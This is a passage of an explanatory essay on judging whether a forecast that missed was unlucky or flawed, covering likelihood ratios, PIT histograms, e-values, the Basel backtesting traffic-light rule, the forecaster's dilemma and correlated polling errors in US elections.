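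A factor of two may still be too much. One commenter on the post objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano mostly agreed, and moved his line about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. The likelihood ratio of two compares the two forecasts, but people wanted to know who understood AI better, and a forecast made after a few hours' thought is a poor measure of that.

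Luck in the choice of problems weakens the evidence too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The medal was therefore weak evidence about recent progress. Christiano had allowed for such luck in his forecast. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem but 8% to one winning gold, because there would be four contests and one might well be easy for machines.

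### The chance that the argument is wrong

A reviewer can also do the calculation before anything has happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. A report like that can only give the chance of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for "the argument is sound", the overall chance is

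P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance of both a flawed argument and a catastrophe is then one in a million, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about a thousand times what the report stated. If the catastrophe did occur, the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to have been flawed than sound.

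The true error rate is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though these errors can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

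For example, physicists assessing the safety of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth by creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate of the risk was even lower. The conclusion of a flawed argument can therefore survive correction, but the physicists' stated confidence was still unjustified.

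When a catastrophe's stated probability is one in a billion, practically any other figure is higher, so an unknown flaw in the model probably means the risk was understated. At a stated probability of 40%, the flaw could just as well mean the risk was overstated. The correction for unknown flaws also matters much less at moderate probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, it moves 10% to 10.001%.

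The formula gives the benchmark forecast a more realistic tail. With a 95% chance that the forecast is sound and has normal tails, and a 5% chance that the rival is right, the chance of a score of 80% or more is 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.29, or about 1.5%, thirty times the chance under the bell curve alone. The second term makes up about 97% of the total, which matches the reviewer's verdict after the event. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of having misjudged the pace of progress can't consistently treat a score of 80% or more as a 1 in 2,000 event.

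The formula doesn't give a value for P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest part to estimate. They recommend adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, since both would then have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. A forecaster could similarly estimate next year's top score from both expert judgement and a trend line, and widen the forecast's tails if the two disagree.

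### Rivals invented after the event

All of this depends on having a rival explanation, and anyone can invent one that fits perfectly once the result is known. After a score of 80%, a reviewer could claim that the benchmark was bound to reach exactly 80%. That explanation gives the result a probability of 1, while the forecast with normal tails gave a score that rounds to 80% a probability of about 1 in 5,000. If the reviewer gives the new explanation the whole 5% prior, the probability of a flaw is 99.6%, or 98.5% if the forecast had Student t tails. The same method would find a flaw in every forecast. According to Taleb, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had the same complaint about finance models that explained crashes by adding jumps after the event, and he liked to quote a saying attributed to John von Neumann, that with four parameters he could fit an elephant.

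A rival like this fits the score perfectly, but it should have a very low prior, because if the score had been 62%, the reviewer would have said it was bound to be 62%. There are 101 such explanations, one for each whole-number score from 0% to 100%, and they have to share the 5% between them. If they share it equally, each gets about 0.05%, and the chance of a flaw is then 73% with normal tails and 39% with Student t tails.

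I would not want to lean too hard on the equal shares.

Some of those explanations were more plausible than others before the result, and a reviewer who knows the result will tend to overrate the one that came true. The safest explanations to use are those somebody wrote down beforehand, because they can't have been chosen to suit the result. Before the Olympiad result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%.

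Most forecasters leave no such record, and Taleb warns that Bayesian methods help little without a reliable prior. A reviewer who doesn't have one can instead calculate how high the prior probability of a flaw would need to be for a flaw to be as likely as not after the miss.

| Outcome | Chance under the original forecast or model | Chance under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Prior needed for an even verdict |
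|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score of 80% or more, normal tails | 0.0005 | 0.29 | 580 | 0.17% |
| Benchmark score of 80% or more, Student t tails | 0.009 | 0.29 | 32 | 3% |
| Loss of 10 sigma or more | 1 in 1.31 × 10²³ | 1 in 203 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹% |
| AI gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 | 33% |

Two reviewers with priors of 1% and 5% would both blame the method if the benchmark forecast had normal tails. If it had Student t tails, they would disagree, and they could not use the score of 80% to determine who was right.

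## Testing a forecaster's track record

The two reviewers who disagreed about the score of 80% could look at the forecaster's other forecasts. If the 90% intervals were too narrow, outcomes will keep landing outside them, and bad luck becomes a worse explanation with each miss. Tests for this assume that the forecasts are independent and that nobody picked them for their outcomes.

### PIT histograms

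A reviewer can compare forecasts of different quantities on a common scale by converting each outcome to a *PIT value* (probability integral transform), which is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the benchmark forecast was a normal curve, a top score of 50% has a PIT value of 0.5, a score of 62% has 0.91, and the actual score of 80% has 0.9995. If the forecast had Student t tails instead, a score of 80% has a PIT value of 0.991.

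A calibrated forecaster should see a tenth of outcomes in the lowest tenth of the predictive distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. A histogram of the PIT values should therefore be roughly flat. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe the usual departures from this. Biased forecasts give a slope, intervals that are too narrow give a U, and intervals that are too wide give a hump. For 100 forecasts with normal curves, the expected counts are:

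| Forecaster | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10 | 20 | 10 | Flat |
| Medians too low by one standard deviation | 1 | 12 | 39 | Slopes up to the right |
| Intervals half the right width | 26 | 10 | 26 | U |
| Intervals twice the right width | Under 1 | 39 | Under 1 | Hump |

Histograms of small samples are uneven even when the forecaster is calibrated. With 20 forecasts and ten bars, each bar is expected to hold two forecasts, but on average 1.2 bars will be empty. A reviewer who looks for a shape in so few forecasts will often find one that arose by chance.

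A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts were good, either. The climatological forecaster described earlier, who knew only the long-run pattern, would have one. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, making the histogram flat even when every forecast is wrong. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, discuss an "unfocused" forecaster who knows the true distribution but tosses a coin before each forecast, then moves half of the probability up by one unit on heads or down by one unit on tails.

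### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, but they happen 20% of the time. A reviewer can count the events and reject the 10% if there are too many. To choose the number of forecasts, the reviewer first has to choose two error rates. Suppose a calibrated forecaster should fail the test only 5% of the time, and this miscalibrated one should fail it 80% of the time. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then gives

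N = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard normal curve with 5% and 20% of the probability above them.

The formula slightly understates the number of forecasts needed because it treats counts as if they varied smoothly. With 69 forecasts, the reviewer would expect about 7 events if the 10% forecast is right and about 14 if the true rate is 20%. Rejecting the forecast at 12 or more events gives a false alarm 4% of the time and catches the miscalibrated forecaster 75% of the time. NIST recommends a correction that would raise the 69 to 79. In NIST's own example, a factory manager wants to detect a rise in the share of defective products from 10% to 20%. Because the manager accepts only a 10% risk of missing the rise, the test needs 102 items, or 112 with the correction.

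The number of forecasts needed to detect an error depends heavily on its size. If the "10%" events actually happen 30% of the time, about 20 forecasts are enough. If they happen 15% of the time, the reviewer needs about 250. Telling a true rate of 2% from a stated 1% takes about 790. Someone who makes ten independent forecasts of 10% a year would need seven years to make the 69 required to detect a true rate of 20%, and may well have changed methods by then.

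### Betting against the forecaster

The reviewer also has to choose the number of forecasts in advance. Suppose a reviewer tests the forecaster after 20 forecasts, rejecting at 5 or more events, and again after 69, rejecting at 12 or more. Each test alone gives a false alarm about 4% of the time, but a calibrated forecaster has a 7% chance of failing at least one. A reviewer who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every outcome indefinitely will eventually reject every forecaster.

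Waiting to test a model can also hide a bias. Arnold and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point is invalid because the forecaster decided to run it after seeing the data. If the forecaster waits and the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the full-year histogram could look flat.

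*E-values* solve this problem by turning the test into a bet. A sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that certain events have a 10% chance. The stake doubles whenever one of them happens and shrinks to 0.889 of its size whenever one doesn't. If the 10% is right, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1.

The sceptic can't expect to make money from a calibrated forecaster, so a large stake is evidence against the forecaster. The e-value is the size of the stake. If the forecaster is calibrated, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The reviewer can therefore check after every outcome and reject calibration as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

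If four of the first ten events happen, the stake is 2⁴ × 0.889⁶, or about 7.9, which is suggestive but below the threshold. If the eleventh event happens too, the stake rises to about 16. If the twelfth also happens, making six in twelve, it reaches about 32, and the reviewer can reject the 10%. If none of the next ten events happened, the stake would fall to about 10, but the rejection would stand because the theorem applies to the highest value the stake reaches.

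The multipliers are the likelihood ratios of a rival who gives each event a 20% chance: 20/10 is 2, and 80/90 is 0.889. The sceptic has to choose the rival before the outcome, which rules out the after-the-event explanations that made a single miss hard to judge. A poorly chosen rival weakens the bet. With a 50% rival, the sceptic would have had 18 after four events in ten, but would lose money in the long run against a true rate of 20%, even though the forecaster was miscalibrated. E-values let the reviewer stop early when the evidence is strong, but the sceptic with the 20% rival would still need about 70 forecasts on average to reach the threshold, roughly as many as the ordinary test needs.

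For forecasts of quantities, the sceptic bets on the PIT values. Arnold and colleagues use rivals from the *beta* family, curves on the range from 0 to 1 that can be flat, sloped, U-shaped or humped. They fit the curve to the PIT values so far and multiply the stake by its height at the next PIT value. One U-shaped curve in this family has a height of 0.64 at 0.5, so a sceptic using it loses about a third of the stake when the outcome equals the median. On the 80% benchmark score, the same sceptic would turn a stake of 1 into 14 if the forecast had normal tails and 3.4 if it had Student t tails, both short of 20.

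### Inflation forecasts from 1986 to 2025

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, August 2026) applied this test to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The forecasts came from nine models that the economists trained themselves, not from central banks. They trained the models on the first 40% of each region's data, then moved forward a month at a time until April 2025, re-estimating the models as they went. This gave 470 one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area. They also tested forecasts for 3, 6 and 12 months ahead.

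The simplest model forecast that inflation would stay where it was, with bell-shaped uncertainty around that value. An autoregression extrapolated from inflation's recent changes. Three Bayesian vector autoregressions forecast inflation jointly with other series such as interest rates and money supply, and a dynamic factor model summarized such series as a few common movements. The others were a machine-learning method called a distributional random forest and two forecasts based on recent inflation history.

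Grob and colleagues treated an e-value of around 100 as a clear rejection. They compared the results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full sample, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and an even spread. Its p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the forecasts are calibrated. These are some of the results for forecasts one month ahead:

| Model | Region | Highest e-value | When the evidence built up | Full-sample p-value |
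|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregressions | United States | 10²² to 10³⁰ | 2008–2009 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| Bayesian vector autoregressions | Euro area | 10¹⁵ to 10²⁹ | 2021–2022 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Dynamic factor model | Euro area | About 10⁷ | From late 2022 | 0.82 |
| Autoregression | United States | 18,000 | Mostly the 1990s | 0.26 |
| No change | Euro area | 1,200 | The inflation surge after the pandemic | 0.66 |

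The full-sample test rejected none of these forecasts. The Bayesian vector autoregressions did worst because their intervals were too narrow, which became clear during the financial crisis and the later surge in prices. The euro-area factor model seems to have been calibrated for about a decade. Its intervals were too narrow in 2022 and 2023 and roughly right again afterwards. A test on the full sample of 175 months can fail to detect two bad years.

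The comparison slightly understates what full-sample testing can detect. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is fairly insensitive to an excess of values near 0 and 1, which narrow intervals produce. The American histograms for the Bayesian models were clearly U-shaped over the whole period, so a reviewer who looked at them would have seen a problem that the p-values did not reveal. A different full-sample test would probably have detected it too.

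The e-values also failed in some cases. In the 1990s, the American factor model's intervals were too wide, and the sceptic made money by betting that outcomes would cluster near the middle of the forecast distributions. When the intervals became too narrow in the early 2000s, the sceptic kept making the same bet and lost money, so the e-value fell although the forecasts were no better. The e-value for the euro-area random forest's one-month-ahead forecasts reached about 100, then stayed below 1 for most of the period, while the full-sample test gave a p-value of 0.004. At longer horizons, where monthly forecasts overlap, the e-values also missed some failures that the full-sample test found, so a careful reviewer would use both.

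Grob and colleagues conclude that the simple models often gave the most reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, and call the no-change forecast and the autoregression surprisingly well calibrated. That is fair in comparison with the Bayesian models. But both simple models had e-values above 100 for the United States and the euro area one month ahead, so they also failed by the study's own standard.

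### Calibration in the tails

A forecaster can pass these tests and still give badly wrong odds for extreme outcomes. Allen and colleagues therefore define *tail calibration*, which concerns only outcomes above a high threshold. A reviewer first checks whether outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts implied. The reviewer then calculates new PIT values from the part of each forecast above the threshold, to check whether the amounts by which outcomes exceed it are consistent with the forecasts.

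With a threshold of 65% in the benchmark example, the top of the forecaster's 90% interval, a score of 80% has a new PIT value of 0.99 if the forecast had normal tails, so it was extreme even among scores above 65%. If the forecast had Student t tails, the value is 0.82, so the score was fairly ordinary for a miss.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snowfall at 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting a weather model's output, one using a logistic curve and the other a curve designed for extreme values. The logistic forecasts had the better average score, by about 1%, and most people would have called them reliable under the usual checks. But their tails were too light, and they failed both tail checks at 10 and 15 millimetres. The extreme-value forecasts did much better. The logarithmic score and other proper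 scores can't be relied on to catch this kind of flaw, because for any proper score it is possible to construct a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

Few outcomes are extreme enough to test the tails of a forecast. A threshold of 15 millimetres is roughly the 99.5th percentile, so even this large dataset has only about 400 cases above it. A lower threshold gives more cases, but they are less extreme. The extreme-value forecasts clearly failed the check on amounts at 5 millimetres but passed it at 15 millimetres, with a p-value of 0.83. The pass may partly reflect the smaller sample, since there were about a sixth as many cases at the higher threshold. Someone with 69 forecasts should expect only three or four outcomes above the 95th percentile, and probably none or one above the 99th. No forecaster of annual benchmark scores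 has nearly enough data for a serious test of the tails.

More sophisticated models don't remove the problem. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tested a linear model, a neural network and a generative model on wind speeds at 124 British weather stations. All three were poorly calibrated for extreme winds. Penalising this during training improved those forecasts, but made the forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated.

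### The traffic-light rule for banks

Bank supervisors have to act on a track record even when it is short. The Basle (now Basel) Committee, an international body of supervisors, set out rules for this in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank that uses its own risk model states an amount that its trading loss should stay below with 99% probability. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. Supervisors count the exceptions over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

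Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, and supervisors normally do nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where supervisors normally raise the bank's capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The increase grows with each additional exception. Ten or more put the model in the red zone, where the increase is automatic. The 1996 rules raised the multiplier on the bank's requirement from 3 to 3.4 at five exceptions and to 4 at ten. In the current rules, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the middle zone is called amber and the multipliers are smaller, but the proportional increases are the same, 13% at five exceptions and 33% at ten.

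The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for each possible cut-off. The last column below is the likelihood ratio for exactly that many exceptions, comparing a model that really covers 97% of days with one that covers 99%.

| Cut-off | Accurate model fails | 98% model passes | 97% model passes | 95% model passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
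| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% | 15 |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% | 440 |

If losses follow a normal curve, a model with 97% coverage has a loss estimate that is about a fifth too small. Even with 250 observations a year, no single cut-off gives both a low risk of failing an accurate model and a low risk of passing each of the inaccurate ones. A cut-off of seven exceptions fails very few accurate models, but it passes more than a third of those with 97% coverage and three-quarters of those with 98%. The Basel Committee chose three zones for this reason.

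Where to put a cut-off depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose every model covers either 99% or 97% of days. A supervisor who wants to keep the expected cost low should act when

likelihood ratio × prior odds of a flaw × (cost of missing a flaw ÷ cost of a false alarm) > 1.

Whether a given number of exceptions justifies action depends on how common flawed models are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If sound and flawed models are equally common and missing a flaw is as harmful as a false alarm, the supervisor should act at five exceptions, because the likelihood ratio is 0.5 at four and 1.6 at five. If nine models in ten are sound, the cut-off rises to seven. If missing a flaw is also ten times as harmful as a false alarm, perhaps because the bank might fail, the cut-off drops back to five.

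Forecasters also risk either rebuilding a sound method or keeping a broken one. If an AI laboratory uses a forecast to decide when to have security measures ready, and being late would be much worse than being early, it should need less evidence than a hobbyist before revising a forecast that ran too low. An e-value threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5%, but the mathematics doesn't establish that 5% is the right limit for everyone.

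The rule counts exceptions and ignores their size, so a bank with three 25-sigma losses in a year and no other exceptions would be in the green zone. The Basle Committee did tell supervisors that an exception far above the stated loss is more worrying than one slightly above it.

### Seven explanations for an exception

The Basle Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", and gave supervisors a list of possible explanations for an exception:

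1. The bank's systems recorded its positions wrongly.
2. Someone calculated the volatilities or correlations wrongly, for example by dividing by 250 instead of 225.
3. The model was too coarse for some of the bank's investments.
4. The loss was a very improbable random event.
5. Markets moved by more than the model had considered likely.
6. Markets did not move together in the way the model assumed.
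7. The bank's positions changed, or some other income event occurred, after it had calculated the risk.

The Committee grouped the fourth, fifth and sixth as bad luck or unanticipated market movements, and treated all three leniently because they will sometimes affect any model that relies on past market behaviour. Only the fourth is clearly bad luck as defined earlier. The fifth and sixth count as bad luck only if the bank could not have known that its estimates were out of date or that it should allow for larger moves. The Committee also accepted that a sudden change in the markets could push an accurate model into the red zone, but wanted supervisors to allow this excuse only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

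A supervisor can't tell from a count of exceptions which of the seven causes is responsible, because five exceptions caused by a programming error look the same as five caused by a market panic. PIT histograms and e-values narrow the possibilities by showing the direction of the error and when it began, but several causes can still fit. For example, the Bayesian inflation models might have failed in 2008 because their intervals had been too narrow for years and calm conditions had hidden the problem, or because the economy changed in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

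The rules therefore require banks to document and explain every exception, and the Basle Committee encouraged banks to break the results down by trading unit. If most of the exceptions came from one overseas office, a supervisor would want to check how that office reports its positions before asking the bank to change its volatility model.

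## Counting misses: selection and correlation

Most people who review forecasts see only the ones that went badly, because people rarely ask for a post-mortem on the others. A supervisor who counts a bank's exceptions, by contrast, sees every trading day. Several of the bad forecasts may also have missed for the same reason, in which case counting them separately counts the same evidence several times.

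### Choosing forecasts because they missed

*Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026), published the day after the US midterms, listed races in which the final polling average had understated the Democrats, by more than nine points in the worst cases. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) looked at every race with at least 95% of the votes counted and found that Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the list would think the polls had done much worse than they did.

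Sound forecasters have bad misses too. Someone who makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a 1-in-20 chance of a surprise, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one surprise. If a US presidential election forecast gives calibrated 95% intervals for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, two or three of the 51 results should fall outside them. If the errors are also independent, there is only a 7% chance that none will. A post-mortem that starts from the two or three worst states will therefore usually find misses, even when the intervals are calibrated.

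A reviewer who knows how many forecasts a miss was picked from can correct for this. If each of *n* independent forecasts has probability *p* of missing by at least a given amount, the chance that the worst one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The benchmark forecaster who expected 50% gave a 0.05% chance to a score of 80% or more if the forecast had normal tails, and a 0.9% chance if it had Student t tails. If the reviewer picked this forecast because it was the worst of 20, the chances become 1% and 17%, so the miss is fairly ordinary with Student t tails.

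The public also selects by outcome. Courts examine seismologists' reassurances only if an earthquake follows, and the consequences are sometimes serious. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors accused six scientists and an official of failing to warn the public, and a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter in 2012. The scientists won their acquittal in Italy's supreme court only in 2015.

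### The forecaster's dilemma

Selection can even reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. As in the earlier example with μ, the perfect forecaster knows it, and the climatological one, here called unconditional, always says 0. The extremist knows μ but deliberately adds 2.5 to it. These are their mean absolute errors (the average size of the error, ignoring its direction) over 10,000 outcomes:

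| Forecaster | Forecast | Error on all outcomes | Error on the largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | μ | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from always predicting one.

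The reversal happens because extreme outcomes are usually due partly to noise, which nobody could have forecast. The predictable part accounts for a third of the variance, so when the outcome is 2, μ is only 0.67 on average. The perfect forecaster's average forecast is then 1.33 too low, while the extremist's, at 3.17, is 1.17 too high. When the outcome is above about 1.9, the extremist does better on average. With much less noise, the perfect forecaster would do better on extreme outcomes too, so the dilemma is worst in fields where even the best forecasts are poor.

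It also occurs with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a vector autoregression had the worst average logarithmic score. When they counted only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation, it had the best score, and the model that was best overall dropped to third. A central bank that held post-mortems only after inflation surges might therefore have switched to its worst model. However, the second ranking is based on only about ten quarters, so luck may have affected it.

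Some pollsters resemble a mild version of the extremist. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues found in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* that Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024. But these firms may tend to publish numbers that favour Republicans in most elections, which makes them more accurate whenever the average poll overstates the Democrats. A similar analysis found no such advantage in 2022, when the average poll did not overstate the Democrats.

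A pollster's accuracy in two elections is more impressive if the other polls erred in opposite directions, because a constant lean can't explain it. According to Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, the polls overstated the Democrats in 2024 and understated them in 2026, yet AtlasIntel stood out for its accuracy both times, although the 2026 ranking was its own. Selection might explain this record, since 86 firms published polls in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. If the same 86 firms finished in random order each time, the chance that at least one would make the top five twice would be about one in four.

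### Grouping by forecast, weighting scores and reviewing hits

A reviewer can avoid the dilemma by grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. In the simulation, outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster predicts 1 and also when the extremist predicts 3.5, which makes the extremist's bias of 2.5 obvious. A reviewer of benchmark forecasts could take every forecast with a median between 40% and 60%, including those nobody complained about, and check how often the score landed above the forecast's interval.

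Sometimes extreme outcomes matter more, and the reviewer wants a score that reflects this. Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight doesn't work, because it rewards forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If *g*(*y*) is what the forecaster believes and *w*(*y*) is the weight on outcome *y*, the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a distribution proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*). If every outcome below 65% has zero weight, the forecaster does best by stating that the outcome is certain to be above 65%.

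Weighted scoring rules correct this by also penalizing false alarms. One of them, the *censored likelihood score*, applies the full logarithmic score to outcomes above a threshold. For any outcome below the threshold, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes in that range. Our benchmark forecaster gave scores above 65% a 5% chance, so in a year when the top score stays below 65%, the penalty is 0.05. A rival who gives such scores a 90% chance every year receives a penalty of 2.30. Under this rule, the perfect forecaster in the simulation scores 0.16 and the extremist 2.21, so the perfect forecaster correctly ranks ahead of the extremist.

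These scores can also reward the wrong forecaster. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave extreme outcomes the smallest probability, even if that probability was too small. When Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, raising the threshold made tests based on two of the weighted scores more likely to favor an incorrect, thin-tailed forecast. The ordinary logarithmic score, applied to every outcome, often did as well or better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain why. By this lemma, no test separates two fully specified distributions better than one based on their likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores. A forecaster with a short record should probably use the ordinary score.

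Reviewing hits matters for finding causes as well as for scoring. Suppose eight of a forecaster's ten misses relied on a straight trend line. If 72 of the forecaster's 90 hits did too, trend lines were equally common in both groups, at 80%, so the misses are no evidence against them. If only 36 of the hits did, trend lines were twice as common among the misses, and the reviewer has a reason to suspect them.

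### How many forecasts ten forecasts are worth

Even a reviewer who includes every forecast can overcount misses. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 10% chance in each of five states, and the candidate wins all five. The sceptic described earlier, whose stake doubles whenever a 10% event happens, would turn a stake of 1 into 32 and reject the forecaster. But if the five states always vote the same way, the sceptic has won only one bet and should have 2.

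Most cases lie between independence and complete agreement. If *n* forecast errors each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For independent errors it would be σ²/*n*. The correlated forecasts therefore reveal as much about the forecaster's average error as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

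Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or 1.8.

| Forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 51 | 51 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 438 | 438 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Adding forecasts soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/ρ. AI benchmarks have the same problem, since a model that does unexpectedly well on one coding test will probably do so on others.

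Correlation also makes the number of misses on one night vary much more, even for a calibrated forecaster. With 51 states, the average is still two or three. But if the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that every state falls inside its 95% interval is 37%, compared with 7% if the errors are independent. The chance of ten or more misses rises from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 15. A night with no misses is therefore weak evidence that the intervals were right, as The Economist's team recognised in 2020, and a night with many misses is weaker evidence against them than it looks.

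By Morris's count, Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races in the 2026 midterms. If the races were independent and each error was equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more in the same direction would be about 1 in 230. This shows that the error was systematic, but the 18 misses aren't 18 separate reasons to distrust the polls. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, makes a similar point about the national polls, which understated the Democrats' lead by about five points. An error of that size is just about within the margin of error of a single poll, but random errors would mostly have cancelled in the average of more than 20 polls, so the polls must have shared a fault.

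### Three errors in one direction

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' main professional body in the United States, has commissioned a review of the polls after each of the last three presidential elections. The reviews use *signed errors*, which keep the direction of the error. This matters because a pollster who is 5 points too high in one race and 5 too low in another has no bias. The usual convention is outcome minus forecast, but AAPOR subtracts the other way round, so a positive number means that the polls were too favourable to the Democrats. Pasek and colleagues give these averages for all the contests they covered, measured on the Democrats' lead over the Republicans:

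| Election | Overstatement of the Democrats' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| 2016, presidential | 3.1 |
| 2018, midterm | 0.1 |
| 2020, presidential | 4.6 |
| 2022, midterm | −0.6 |
| 2024, presidential | 2.7 |

The direction of the polling errors in the three presidential years is, on its own, very weak evidence that polls are biased towards Democrats, though many people draw that conclusion. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2017), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, the first of the three reviews, found no consistent favouritism and called the direction of the error in any given election "tantamount to a coin flip". A fair coin lands the same way three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. People also noticed these three elections because their errors all went the same way. Over the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, a fair coin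 would have a 67% chance of producing at least one run of three.

The sizes of the errors provide more evidence. From 2000 to 2012, the national presidential polls were typically off by 2.3 points in either direction. In 2016, 2020 and 2024 they overstated the Democrats by 1.0, 3.7 and 2.5 points, an average of 2.4. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average that far from zero over three elections has about a 15% chance, after allowing for the typical error being based on only four elections. The state polls are stronger evidence of bias. Their typical error was 1.4 points before 2016, but from 2016 to 2024 they overstated the Democrats by an average of 3.3, which has a 1.5% chance by the same calculation. The true chances are probably somewhat higher, because four elections are a small baseline and the national polls missed by 6 points in 1980.

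Counting polls instead of elections would overstate this evidence, because the polls' errors are correlated. The state polls' shared error has varied by about 2.4 points between presidential elections since 2000, and in 2020 individual swing-state polls scattered by about 3.3 points around their state's average. This implies a correlation of 2.4²/(2.4² + 3.3²), or roughly 0.35, between the errors of any two polls. The 438 state polls from the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign therefore provide about as much evidence on whether polls lean towards one party as three independent polls would.

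The midterms are evidence against a permanent lean in the polls. If polls always overstated Democrats by 3.5 points, the average of the three presidential years, the polling errors of 2018 and 2022 would be about 13 times less likely than if there were no lean. This assumes that midterm errors vary around the lean as much as national errors did before 2016.

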